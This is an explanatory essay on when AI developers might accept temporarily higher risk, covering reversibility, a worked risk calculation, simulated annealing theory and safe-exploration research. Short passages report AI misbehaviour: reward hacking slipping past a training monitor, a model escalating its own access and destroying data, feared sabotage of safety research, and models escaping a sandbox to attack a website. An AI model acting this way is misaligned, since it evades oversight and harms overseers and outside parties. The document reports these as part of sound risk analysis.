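# When AI development should accept temporarily higher risk: exploratory steps, reversibility and limits

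## What it means to accept a temporary increase in risk

AI developers usually try to make each version of a system at least as safe as the last, but they sometimes deliberately run a riskier version for a while because they expect to learn from it or use it to reach a better system. They may give a model to a few users before anyone understands it well, train bad behaviour into it to weaken that behaviour later, or switch off its refusals to measure what it can do. In each case, someone has to decide whether the extra risk is worth taking, and the decision is hardest when nobody can undo the step.

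OpenAI faced such a decision in 2025 with gpt-oss, a language model whose weights it planned to publish. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI first built a deliberately more dangerous copy to find out what an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars could get out of the model. Researchers rewarded the copy for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, then trained it further on biology and hacking tasks. The copy mostly scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already placed under its threshold for high risk. OpenAI published the original and kept the copy private.

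### Configurations and the steps between them

A configuration is an AI system as it stands at one moment: its weights, code, tools and safeguards, and whatever its operator lets it access. Two configurations can have the same weights but carry different risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) presents "two configurations" of one new model, released in June 2026. Claude Fable 5, the form for the general public, has classifiers that detect requests about hacking, biology and a few other subjects and pass them to an older model. Claude Mythos 5 runs without the relevant safeguards, and only vetted partners can use it. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

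A search process is any procedure that tries configurations one after another and uses the results to choose the next. Engineers who adjust a model between rounds of testing are running one, and so is a program that rewrites an agent's code, scores each rewrite and picks one to build on. Interim risk is the chance of harm while an intermediate configuration is running.

An exploratory step is a move to a configuration in order to learn something or reach a later configuration, rather than because it is the best one known. The definition depends on motive, so a company that ships a riskier model because it sells better is not taking an exploratory step.

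OpenAI made its dangerous copy only to gain information, but other exploratory steps are stages in making the final system. In inoculation prompting, for instance, a developer trains a model under an instruction that describes or permits an unwanted behaviour, then drops the instruction. The behaviour then tends to be weaker. Anthropic has trained its own models this way, though *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports only partial protection against reward hacking (gaming the score instead of doing the task). The method can also interfere with oversight. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of its Claude Mythos Preview model, describes a test in which the company's training monitor let one reward hack through because the inoculating instruction had described it as permissible.

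### Evaluating, adopting and exposing

Arguments about risky configurations often go wrong because people treat evaluating one, adopting it and exposing others to it as the same act.

Developers evaluate a candidate model by running it in isolation and measuring it, and they can still discard it. OpenAI came close to doing so with GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026, it chose not to release the model over safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

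Adopting a candidate means starting to rely on it, either for the developer's own work or as the base for the next version. A search program evaluates a poor candidate by scoring it, and adopts it by building new candidates from it. Inside a company, adoption usually means internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes this from development, when the tool exists but does no real work yet. The paper points out that internal systems often have fewer safeguards than public ones and far wider access. Such a system may read private code, launch training runs or call on other AI systems. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes researchers who warn that companies have often left out internal safeguards altogether.

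Exposure begins when people outside the developer can use the candidate or be harmed by it. *California SB 53* (2025) uses a similar threshold, defining "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. The law sets separate duties for extensive internal use. A developer can also increase exposure gradually by releasing a model to progressively larger groups, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists as a way to find faults before the model is widely available.

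Mythos Preview suggests a reason to go beyond evaluation, even though evaluation is much safer. Anthropic used the model internally before releasing it to a small set of customers, and the most concerning early behaviour appeared in complex internal work, not in the evaluation suite. The company then added training tasks that penalise, among other things, escalating one's own access and destroying data to get round an obstacle. But it also wrote that it was "not aware of the level of risk" when it first deployed the model internally, so this was closer to a risk discovered afterwards than to one deliberately accepted. Isolation can also fail. *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (2026) describes how OpenAI models broke out of a closed test in July 2026 and attacked another company's website.

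### Degrees of reversibility

A step is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier situation at any acceptable cost. Between that and a step that costs nothing to undo there is a good deal of room:

- A setting switched back. Two days after Fable 5 came out, Anthropic documented a change to how one of its safeguards behaved. Changes of this sort are cheap, although whatever happened under the old setting has still happened.
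- A model withdrawn. The developer can stop running it, but the code it wrote and the decisions people based on its answers stay in place until somebody finds and corrects them. On one danger, that Mythos Preview might sabotage safety research, Anthropic argued that most of the harm would be reversible "if caught reasonably quickly". Reversibility here depends on how good the monitoring is.
- Data leaked. The owner can close the leak and replace stolen passwords. Medical records and trade secrets have no replacement, and copies may sit anywhere.
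- Weights published. They "cannot be recalled", as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts it, and users can remove the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning, that is, by training the model a little further on data of their own. A hosting site can delete a harmful variant but cannot reach private copies. For this reason the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats tests like OpenAI's as a necessary step before release, and wants developers to consider the whole range of variants that others could make.
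- A successor trained with the model's help. Training on one model's outputs often passes its tendencies to the next, and Anthropic notes that early training of Mythos Preview used transcripts from earlier models, which had themselves learned from still earlier ones. Deleting the parent does nothing about this. The developer could in principle train the successor again without the suspect data, provided it knows which data that is and is willing to pay for the run.

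### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical system carries a 0.1% chance of a serious incident each week, and its developer expects to run it for 200 weeks. If the weeks are independent and the weekly chance is $r$, the chance of at least one incident in $n$ weeks is $1-(1-r)^n$. If the developer changes nothing, the chance over the full 200 weeks is $1-0.999^{200}$, or about 18%.

The developer could instead rebuild the system, running a rougher configuration for ten weeks at a weekly risk of 1%. If the rebuild works, the weekly risk drops to 0.02% for the remaining 190 weeks, and the total risk is $1-0.99^{10}\times 0.9998^{190}$, about 13%. If the rebuild fails, the developer goes back to the old system and its weekly risk of 0.1%.

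| Path | Weekly risk | Chance of at least one incident |
|---|---|---|
| Staying put | 0.1% for 200 weeks | 18% |
| Detour that succeeds | 1% for 10 weeks, then 0.02% for 190 | 13% |
| Detour that fails | 1% for 10 weeks, then 0.1% for 190 | 25% |

Let $p$ be the chance that the rebuild works. Rebuilding is the better choice when $13p+25(1-p)<18$, or when $p$ exceeds about 58%. If the chance is only slightly above 50%, leaving the system alone is better.

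This threshold depends heavily on whether, and how soon, the developer can reverse a failed rebuild. If the developer can tell after two weeks that the rebuild is failing and goes back at once, a 22% chance of success is enough. If it cannot go back at all, and a failed rebuild means a 1% risk every week for all 200 weeks, the total risk after failure is 87% and the required chance of success rises to 93%. Even a rebuild that is certain to work leaves total risk higher than it would otherwise have been until about week 123, because the safer weeks take that long to offset the ten riskier ones. A developer who plans to replace the system within two years would therefore face more total risk by rebuilding.

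This calculation gives every incident the same weight, so a stolen customer database counts as much as an event that is catastrophic under California's law (more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars in damage). Staying put produces 0.2 incidents on average and a successful detour 0.138, of which 0.1 fall in the ten rough weeks. If incidents in those weeks are more than about 1.6 times as harmful as the others, the detour is not worth taking even when success is certain. Incidents could plausibly be that much more harmful in a configuration with its safeguards off.

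Timing also matters when a harm can't be undone. Suppose recovery is impossible after the first incident, so the count of safe weeks ends there. Staying put then gives about 181 safe weeks on average, while a detour certain to succeed gives about 178 because more of its risk comes early. The detour still gives a better chance of reaching week 200 unharmed, so the choice depends on how much there is to protect after week 200.

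The developer gets the improved system, but some of the harm during the ten weeks may fall on people who never heard of the rebuild. A person harmed in week six gains nothing from the safer weeks that follow. Kwon and Casper observe that companies make such choices about internal systems without outside accountability.

The inputs are probably the weakest part of the calculation. If the rough weeks carry 2% each instead of 1%, the total is 21% even when the rebuild works, and no chance of success can justify it. At 0.5% the threshold falls to 25%. Doubling one guess can therefore turn a good bet into a hopeless one, and estimates for real systems are much less precise than that. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change the factors behind one kind of attack. Their answers varied much more for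 quantities such as the number of attempts and the damage done than for probabilities. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found only limited use so far of established hazard-analysis methods on the most advanced AI. Companies also seldom publish figures that could be used in the calculation. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer's safety framework scores zero for stating the risk it will tolerate as severity times probability, and Anthropic gave its overall verdict on Mythos Preview in words: "very low, but higher than for previous models".

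No one kind of evidence supplies all the missing terms. Mathematical theory can establish when a worse step can lead to a better result and when a search can keep its mistakes within a fixed limit, but only for problems that meet its assumptions. Economic models can put a value on waiting to learn more before an irreversible step. Controlled experiments come closest to measuring $p$, the chance that a particular detour works, usually for small models or narrow tasks. Release records document what developers found at each stage, but not what would have happened if they had not taken the next step. An incident report can prove that a harm is possible but says little about its weekly rate. Laws and company rules determine who may take the step and whom they must tell, but not whether the step is wise.

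## Optimisation theory: when a worse step leads to a better result

The simplest way to improve something complicated is to try a small change, keep it if it helps and discard it if it doesn't. Computer scientists call this greedy search. When the aim is to minimise some quantity, a greedy search stops at the first local minimum, a configuration that no single small change improves. A much better configuration, perhaps the best of all (the global minimum), may be only a few changes away, but the search never finds it if every route there starts with a change for the worse. Suppose a team wants to replace both a model and the monitor that watches it, but replacing either alone makes the system worse because each new part works poorly with the old version of the other. If the team insists on improvement at every step, it will never replace either.

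### How simulated annealing works

Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983), in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, proposed a way out, which they borrowed from physics. Metalworkers anneal a metal by heating it and then cooling it slowly, so that its atoms settle into a low-energy arrangement. The algorithm imitates this with a number $T$, the temperature, that controls how readily the search accepts a worse configuration:

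1. Start from any configuration, with $T$ high.
2. Propose a neighbour at random, that is, a configuration one small change away.
3. If the neighbour costs no more than the current configuration, move to it. If it costs more by an amount $d$, move with probability $\exp(-d/T)$ and otherwise stay.
4. Lower $T$ slightly and return to step 2.

The *Simulated Annealing* section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* lists how often the search accepts a worse step at different temperatures. At a temperature of 10, it accepts a step that is one unit worse 90% of the time. At 1 it accepts 37% of such steps, and at 0.25 only 1.8%. The rates fall faster for steps that are three units worse, from 74% to 5% to 0.0006%. The search therefore explores freely at first, while the temperature is high, and later accepts almost no worse steps.

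Kirkpatrick and his co-authors used simulated annealing to lay out and wire computer components, and to plan a travelling salesman's route through up to several thousand cities. Its results since then have been mixed. *Simulated Annealing* (Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis, 1992) reviewed a large set of comparisons. Annealing beat the best traditional methods by at most about 5% at splitting networks in two, and consistently lost to a specialised algorithm on the travelling salesman problem. Accepting worse steps is mainly useful when the problem's structure is unknown.

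### How slowly the temperature must fall

If the temperature falls too fast, the search freezes in a poor local minimum. Hajek (1988), in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*, worked out exactly how slow is slow enough. The depth of a local minimum is the smallest climb in cost that leads out of it to something better. Let $d^*$ be the depth of the deepest local minimum that is not a global one. As $T$ falls towards zero, the probability that the search is at a global minimum tends to 1 if and only if

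$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \exp\left(-\frac{d^*}{T(t)}\right)=\infty .$$

Each term is roughly the chance of escaping the deepest trap at step $t$. If the terms add up to infinity, the search keeps escaping no matter how long it has run. If the sum is finite, the search may stay stuck permanently. For the schedule $T(t)=c/\log(1+t)$, the chance of escape at step $t$ is about $(1+t)^{-d^*/c}$, and the sum is infinite exactly when $c\geq d^*$.

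That cooling is extremely slow, taking about $10^{13}$ steps to reach a temperature of 0.1 when $d^*=c=3$. A common practical schedule, which starts at 10 and multiplies $T$ by 0.97 after each step, gets there in about 150 steps but doesn't meet Hajek's condition. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis also point out that, over very long runs, the known bounds for annealing are weaker than the bound for a search that moves at random. The constants in these bounds are so large that the theory can't even show that annealing is better than checking every configuration. They advise keeping a record of the best configuration found so far, which is easy for a program. A developer can do much the same by saving the old version, as long as it is still possible to go back to it.

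Hajek's theorem requires that the search can reach every state from every other. It also requires weak reversibility, which means that for any two states $x$ and $y$ and any limit $E$ on the objective function, if some path leads from $x$ to $y$ without exceeding $E$, then some path leads back without exceeding $E$. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis use a simpler condition that implies weak reversibility, which is that if $x$ is a neighbour of $y$, then $y$ is a neighbour of $x$.

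Publishing a model's weights violates weak reversibility because there is no way back. Weak reversibility also requires that the way back pass through nothing worse than the way out did. A hospital might adopt an AI system for sorting patients and let its old procedure lapse. If it could then withdraw the system only by going through a period more dangerous than any it met during adoption, Hajek's guarantee would not cover that case either.

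### Long valleys and deep valleys

*How to Escape Local Optima in Black Box Optimisation* (Oliveto, Paixão and colleagues, 2017) compares two ways of getting past a bad region. The paper measures quality rather than cost, so the obstacle is a valley between two peaks. A configuration in its model is a string of $n$ bits. One algorithm never accepts a worse string, but it changes each bit with probability $1/n$, so it occasionally changes several at once and can jump the valley. The other, the Metropolis algorithm, is simulated annealing at a constant temperature. It changes one bit at a time, so it has to pass through the worse strings in the valley.

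The jumping algorithm's average running time grows as $n^{\ell^*}$, where $\ell^*$ is the distance to the first point at least as good as the start. The valley's depth matters only if it changes that distance. The walking algorithm's average running time is roughly $n\,e^{d/T}$, where $d$ is the depth, plus a term proportional to $n$ times the length of the far slope. The table applies these results to a string of 10,000 bits at $T=1$, ignoring constant factors and using the upper bound for walking.

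| Valley | Evaluations when jumping | Evaluations when walking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps down a drop of 3, then 3 steps up a rise of 6 | $10^{20}$ | 600,000 |
| Same length, twice the drop and rise | $10^{20}$ | 30 million |
| Same drop and rise, twice the length | $10^{36}$ | 400,000 |

The valley's length still matters somewhat, because the result holds only if $T$ is low enough, relative to the steepness of the slopes, for the search to tend uphill. A long and gentle valley therefore needs a lower temperature, which makes the search take longer again. Oliveto and his co-authors also show that the time to cross a chain of valleys is only about the time to cross one multiplied by the number of valleys, provided each peak is sufficiently higher than the last.

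The model-and-monitor replacement resembles a short, deep valley. Only two parts have to change, and running a new model under a monitor that can't read it might be disastrous. The team should jump by building and testing the new pair in isolation, then switching both at once. Moving several hundred internal tools from one system of access permissions to another is more like a long, shallow valley. For months some tools follow the old rules and some the new, which is slightly riskier than either system alone. Walking makes sense here because nobody could switch all the tools overnight and expect everything to work. Engineers don't change parts at random, so $n^{\ell^*}$ probably exaggerates how much work a jump would take.

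The Metropolis algorithm can be slower than its rivals even on problems that seem well suited to accepting worse steps. In *How Well Does the Metropolis Algorithm Cope With Local Optima?*, Doerr, El Ghazi El Houssaini and colleagues (2023) studied a "cliff", on which quality rises steadily with the number of ones in the string except for a single sudden drop, so the search needs to accept only one worse step. On most cliffs, the Metropolis algorithm at its best temperature was still slower than a jumping algorithm with a well-chosen mutation rate. Where it was faster, the gain was at most a constant factor. In experiments with 150 bits, it was slower than every other algorithm tested.

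Just below the cliff, every single-bit change is an improvement, but most of these changes lead back to the top. With 150 bits and a drop eight places from the end, 143 of the 150 possible moves undo the step and seven go forward. A developer could easily make the same mistake by accepting a riskier configuration and then making whatever change lowers the risk fastest. That change will often be to restore the old system, so the developer will have taken the extra risk without gaining anything.

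Doerr and colleagues also doubt how much anyone can learn from the valleys in the 2017 paper, which are in effect one-dimensional paths hidden in a much larger space. Two 2026 papers by Ramachandran and Krishnamachari partly answer this. *Escaping Local Minima* derives exact escape times for a one-dimensional basin. By its formula, a search at $T=1$ needs 56 steps on average to climb out of a basin three units deep, and about 1,360 if the depth is six. *Metropolis Random Walks Escape Deep Basins Faster in Higher Dimensions* extends the analysis to cube-shaped basins. Each extra dimension divides the escape time by a factor roughly proportional to the depth, because there are more ways out, but the time still grows exponentially with depth.

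### A five-state example

None of these authors applies annealing to AI governance. They write about circuits, routes and strings of bits, so the link to decisions about AI systems is an analogy. A small example helps show how far the analogy holds.

Take five configurations in a row, with A the present system and E the safest.

| Configuration | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk level | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

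At each step the search proposes one of the adjacent configurations at random (from A, always B) and applies the annealing rule at a fixed temperature. A greedy search stays at A for ever. With $a=e^{-1/T}$, the two-basin formula in *Escaping Local Minima* gives the average number of steps from A to E as

$$5+2a+2a^2+\frac{5}{a}+\frac{2}{a^2}.$$

The next table compares the results at several temperatures with those of a developer who already knows the route and follows it directly. Its last two columns measure kinds of harm that ordinary optimisation leaves out.

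| Search | Steps to reach E | Extra harm on the way | Chance of ending in a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every proposal | 16 | 14 | 17% |
| $T=1$ | 34 | 16 | 11% |
| $T=0.5$ | 151 | 34 | 10% |
| $T=0.25$ | 6,240 | 222 | 10% |
| Known route | 4 | 3 | 5% |

If a bad state wastes only computing time, only the number of steps matters, and the least cautious of the four searches is the quickest. Wandering at random works well with only five states but would be hopeless in a space of realistic size. Once the search has crossed, a high temperature becomes a drawback because the search may wander back. Ramachandran and Krishnamachari therefore tried a hot phase followed by a cold one, and found that the best moment to switch comes later when the predicted escape time is longer. Similarly, a developer who ends an exploratory phase too early can run most of the risk and still be left with the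 old system.

### When visiting a bad state causes harm

If the risk levels represent actual harm per step, the "extra harm" column shows the harm beyond what A would have caused over the same number of steps. The coldest search causes by far the most extra harm, even though it is the least likely to accept a worse step. It repeatedly moves into B and falls back to A, spending about 218 steps in B before it gets across. Being reluctant to accept each worse step is therefore a poor way to limit total harm. Knowing the route works much better, and so does deciding, once the detour has begun, to complete it unless the evidence changes.

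These figures assume that the search can inspect a neighbour and reject it without causing harm. At $T=0.25$ the search inspects B from A and rejects it about 5,900 times. If each inspection means running a dangerous system, the inspections that end in rejection cause harm too. The results for the valleys of Oliveto and colleagues depend heavily on this assumption, because only two of the $n$ possible single-bit changes stay on the path, and every string off it has a quality of minus infinity. With 10,000 bits, the walking algorithm inspects about 5,000 strings for each useful one. Nearly all of them have a quality of minus infinity, but rejecting them only takes time. For an AI developer, this corresponds to testing every candidate in perfect isolation with a test that is never wrong.

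Some researchers have dropped the assumption. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2022), in *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?*, define a class of "safe optimization problems" in which breaking a constraint causes an irreversible loss, such as a wrecked experimental platform or a death. They found that evolutionary search researchers had paid the subject little attention. The difficulty remains even when the objective is correct. As *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) explains, a robot whose score includes a penalty for breaking a vase may still have to break one in training before it learns to avoid it.

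Limiting the harm done during exploration can make the final choice worse, an effect mathematicians have quantified for bandit problems. In these, a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts and finally names the one that seems best. Let $R$ be the total loss during play compared with always using the best machine, and $r$ the expected shortfall of the final choice. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that the smaller the upper bound on $R$, the larger the lower bound on $r$. A survey, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), gives the relation as $r\geq e^{-CR}$ for some positive constant $C$. A developer who allows almost no loss during exploration must therefore accept a weaker guarantee about the system chosen at the end. But the gambler can always go back to any machine, so the only reason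 to accept a loss in these problems is to gain information.

### When the search cannot leave

Suppose there is also a sixth state, F, which nobody can leave, and each step spent in C carries a 5% chance of falling into it, perhaps because an attacker copies the model's weights. The fall is an accident, so the search cannot evaluate F beforehand and reject it.

The last column of the table gives the chance of ending in F before reaching E. Lowering the temperature reduces this chance from 17% to about 10%, but no further, because even a very cold search visits C twice on average before getting past it. The known route visits C once and has a 5% risk.

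Hajek's theorem also no longer applies once the trap is added, because C leads to F and nothing leads back. Without F, the deepest local minimum is A, with a depth of 2, so the schedule $T(t)=c/\log(1+t)$ succeeds for any $c$ of at least 2, and cooling more slowly than necessary only wastes time. With F, no schedule makes success certain. If $c$ is below 2, the search may stay at A forever. If $c$ is between 2 and 4, it ends in either E or F. If $c$ is 4 or above, the search keeps climbing out of E and passing through C, so it is certain to fall into F eventually unless the developer stops it on reaching E. A record of the best configuration does not help the developer once the search is in F.

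A search that runs many candidates side by side can survive some fatal mistakes. *Evolutionary Search in Lethal Environments* (Allmendinger and Knowles, 2011) models a search in which each lethal candidate disappears once evaluated, permanently reducing the population by one. This setup fits a laboratory with twenty cheap robots better than a company with one flagship model. Research on learning algorithms examines such permanent mistakes in more detail, in settings with traps the learner does not know about in advance.

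Whether the detour is worth taking depends on how bad F is. Suppose the developer counts only long-run harm, ignoring the few steps of crossing, and that A causes 2 units of harm per step, E causes none and F causes $L$. The known route is then better than staying at A if $0.05L<2$, which means F must be less than 20 times as harmful as A. A search at $T=1$ is more than twice as likely to fall into F, so its limit is about nine times. Better isolation that cut the chance of falling from C into F to 0.5% would raise the known route's limit to 200 times.

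## Safe exploration research: learning when some mistakes are permanent

The developer in the last example knew where the trap was and how likely a fall was, but a system that learns by trial and error often starts without this information. It may find a trap only by falling into it. Safe exploration researchers study how such a system can still learn and what its designers have to supply beforehand.

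Safe exploration researchers usually work with a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The learner, or agent, follows a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent is often a simulated robot, but the same mathematics applies to a developer who moves from one configuration to the next.

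### Unsafe states and irrecoverable states

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, distinguish unsafe states from irrecoverable ones. An unsafe state is one the engineer counts as a safety violation, such as a collision. An irrecoverable state is not itself a violation, but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one. Their example is a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is already going too fast to stop. A developer may be in much the same position if an attacker has copied its model weights but not yet used them.

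Designers can discourage an agent from entering either kind of state by charging it a penalty $C$ at every step after a violation. How large must $C$ be? Suppose that rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, that the agent values a reward $t$ steps ahead at only $\gamma^t$ of its full amount, and that a violation always follows within $H$ steps of entering an irrecoverable state. Thomas and colleagues prove that an optimal agent will always prefer a safe action to an unsafe one if

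$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}}-r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the penalty has to exceed about 0.11 when $H$ is 10, 1.7 when it is 100, and 23,000 when it is 1,000. A penalty large enough to prevent crashes can therefore be far too small to prevent a harm that takes a long time to appear, because the agent discounts the harm and collects rewards in the meantime.

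When actions have uncertain results, the definition needs to change. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, Xiong, Du and Huang (2023) call a state potentially unsafe if every action available there has some chance of leading, now or later, to an unsafe state. They find these states by working backwards from the end of a run. The definition counts any chance above zero, but outside a simulation almost every state carries some chance of disaster, so a usable rule needs a limit on how much chance is acceptable.

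### Exploring only where there is a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, proposed such a rule. Most earlier algorithms assumed that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can eventually make up for any mistake. A helicopter that has crashed can't. Moldovan and Abbeel instead let the agent explore only if, whenever someone recalls it, it can return home with at least a set probability:

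$$\Pr(\text{return to } s_0 \text{ from } S_T)\geq\delta .$$

Here $s_0$ is the home state, $S_T$ is the agent's state when it is recalled, and $\delta$ is the required probability. This probability accounts for both bad luck and the agent's ignorance of its surroundings.

Listing the safe states and forbidding the rest doesn't work, because safety also depends on how often the agent visits a state. Crossing a weak bridge once may be acceptable even if crossing it every day isn't. The existence of a way back isn't enough either. If the agent has two equally likely maps, and the way home is up on one and left on the other, it doesn't know which route to take, even though one exists in both cases. The rule therefore requires a single return plan that works often enough across all the possibilities.

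Deciding whether any policy satisfies this rule is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. The proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a map. In the puzzle, any one of three facts satisfies each condition, and the solver must decide whether some combination of true and false facts satisfies every condition. On the map, each condition becomes a row of three doors on the way home. A door opens only if its fact holds, and the same fact can control doors in several rows. An agent that doesn't know the facts must solve the puzzle to learn whether it has any chance of getting back. Real plans for undoing a step can have the same structure, because one unknown, such as whether the backups work, may affect several return routes.

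Moldovan and Abbeel avoid this problem by imposing a stricter limit that a computer can check efficiently. As a result, the agent skips some exploration that the original rule would allow. In one small example, the method overestimated the chance of failure by a factor of two.

They tested it on a simulated Mars rover exploring a two-by-one-kilometre area for 15,000 steps. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater it could never leave. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, so a larger number means it learned more.

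| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

Accepting more risk helped a great deal, but dropping the requirement gave the worst result, because the rover quickly got stuck in a crater and could explore no further. The exact figures don't matter much because they come from one terrain, but the result is a clear counterexample to the idea that a safety limit always slows learning. A version that planned with the average of its possible maps did as badly as the unrestricted rover, even with the requirement set at 98%. The rover made a new plan after every step, treating its current position as home, so the 98% applies to each plan and not to the whole expedition.

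### Three ways to count violations

Most later work states the problem differently. The agent maximises its expected reward subject to a limit on expected cost, as in As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\leq d .$$

$J_r$ is the average total reward that policy $\pi$ earns in one episode, meaning one run from start to finish. $J_c$ is the average total cost per episode, and $d$ is the limit on that average. If each collision costs 1 and $d$ is 0.1, the agent may have one collision every ten episodes. It may also have ten collisions in one episode out of every hundred, since the average is the same.

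Many algorithms for this problem meet the limit only once training is over. For a developer thinking about interim risk, the violations during training are the ones that matter, and there are at least three ways to count them:

- The net total adds up each episode's cost minus its limit, so a safe episode cancels an unsafe one.
- A total without cancelling adds up only the excesses. Xiong and colleagues do this at every step, adding $\max(c-\tau,0)$ whenever the agent enters a state with cost $c$, where $\tau$ is the limit for one step.
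- A limit at every step allows no excess at all, however well the rest of the run goes.

A hypothetical warehouse robot works four shifts of three hours each. It may cause at most three units of damage per shift and one unit per hour.

| Shift | Damage in each hour | Shift total minus 3 | Excess over the shift limit | Excess over the hourly limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
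| 2 | 5, 0, 0 | +2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0, 3, 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | −2 | 2 | 6 |

The robot passes by the net total, with two units to spare. If its owner has set a risk budget of four units of excess, the robot passes when the owner counts excess by shift but fails when it is counted by hour. It also breaks a strict hourly limit twice. The problem in shift 3 shows up only in the hourly figures.

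The net total is especially unsuitable for permanent harm. After 100 shifts without damage, the robot could do 303 units of damage in one hour and still pass. A good record is evidence that a system is safe, but it shouldn't offset a disaster. A company faces the same choice of which count to use when it sets a risk budget for a product release.

### What zero violations cost

An agent that knows nothing about its environment can't guarantee zero violations, because its first action might be one. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) likewise note in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* that agents whose only warning is failure itself must fail a few times to learn what failure is.

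Xiong and colleagues calculate how much violation such an agent might need. Their algorithm at first treats every state as safe. It marks a state as unsafe once the observed costs are high enough, then works backwards to find actions that might lead there, and avoids them. With high probability, its total violation without cancelling is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{ST}+S^2AH^2,$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps in an episode and $T$ the number of steps overall. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms. For long runs the square root dominates, so running the agent four times as long only doubles the total violation, and the average per step halves. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the $\sqrt{ST}$ in the worst case. If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least some fixed amount, the agent can recognise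 unsafe states more easily, and the total stops growing with $T$ altogether.

Even in a small world with 100 states, four actions and 20 steps per episode, $S^2AH^2$ is 16 million. Each step can add at most 1 to the total, so the bound is not useful until the agent has taken more than 16 million steps (800,000 episodes). The agent may do much better in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

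To do better from the start, the agent needs prior knowledge. As and colleagues assume that the designer can supply at least one policy already known to satisfy the cost limit, perhaps from a simulator or from recorded demonstrations. Their algorithm then works as follows:

1. From the policies known to be safe, run the one expected to reveal most about how the environment works.
2. Update the set of models that fit the data, and calculate the highest expected cost that any of them gives for each safe policy.
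3. Add a new policy to the safe set if it is close enough to an existing member that its cost must stay below the limit.
4. After a fixed number of episodes, stop exploring and choose the safe policy with the highest reward.

Learning is slower because the agent spends the early episodes expanding its safe set instead of pursuing reward. The search can also get stuck, as a greedy search can, because each new policy has to be close to one already in the set. A much better policy can stay out of reach if every chain of small changes leading to it passes through policies that might break the limit.

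Excessive caution can also leave errors uncorrected, because an agent that treats every unvisited state as dangerous will never visit one to find out whether it is safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications* (Huh and Yang, 2020) therefore has its agent explore with the least safe policy that its safety limit permits. In the paper's example, three of the five states in a corridor are initially known to be safe. The agent steps into the fourth, returns, and adds it to its safe set. But the example tolerates a 10% chance of ending up somewhere unsafe, so the guarantee limits the probability of harm without ruling it out.

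Some papers prove that their agent satisfies safety limits it doesn't know at the start. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that such results need strong assumptions. The assumptions are that the agent has a policy known to be safe with a margin to spare, that someone periodically resets it to the start, and that it can observe how much each action counts against the limits. Outside the laboratory, people usually see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

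### Why an agent that must become optimal tries everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a more general argument against learning by unrestricted trial. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, it eventually does as well as any agent could from its current position. Even an agent that has fallen into a permanent trap meets this standard, because no agent could do better from inside the trap.

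Suppose an agent tries some course of action ten times, never with a good result, and then gives up on it permanently. There is a possible environment that looks exactly like the real one so far, but in which the eleventh attempt brings the highest reward forever. An agent that never makes that attempt isn't optimal there, so it fails the definition. The same reasoning applies to every later attempt and to every course of action the agent keeps having the opportunity to try, so it must try each of them infinitely often. If one of them has at least some fixed chance $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving $k$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k$, which falls to zero as $k$ grows.

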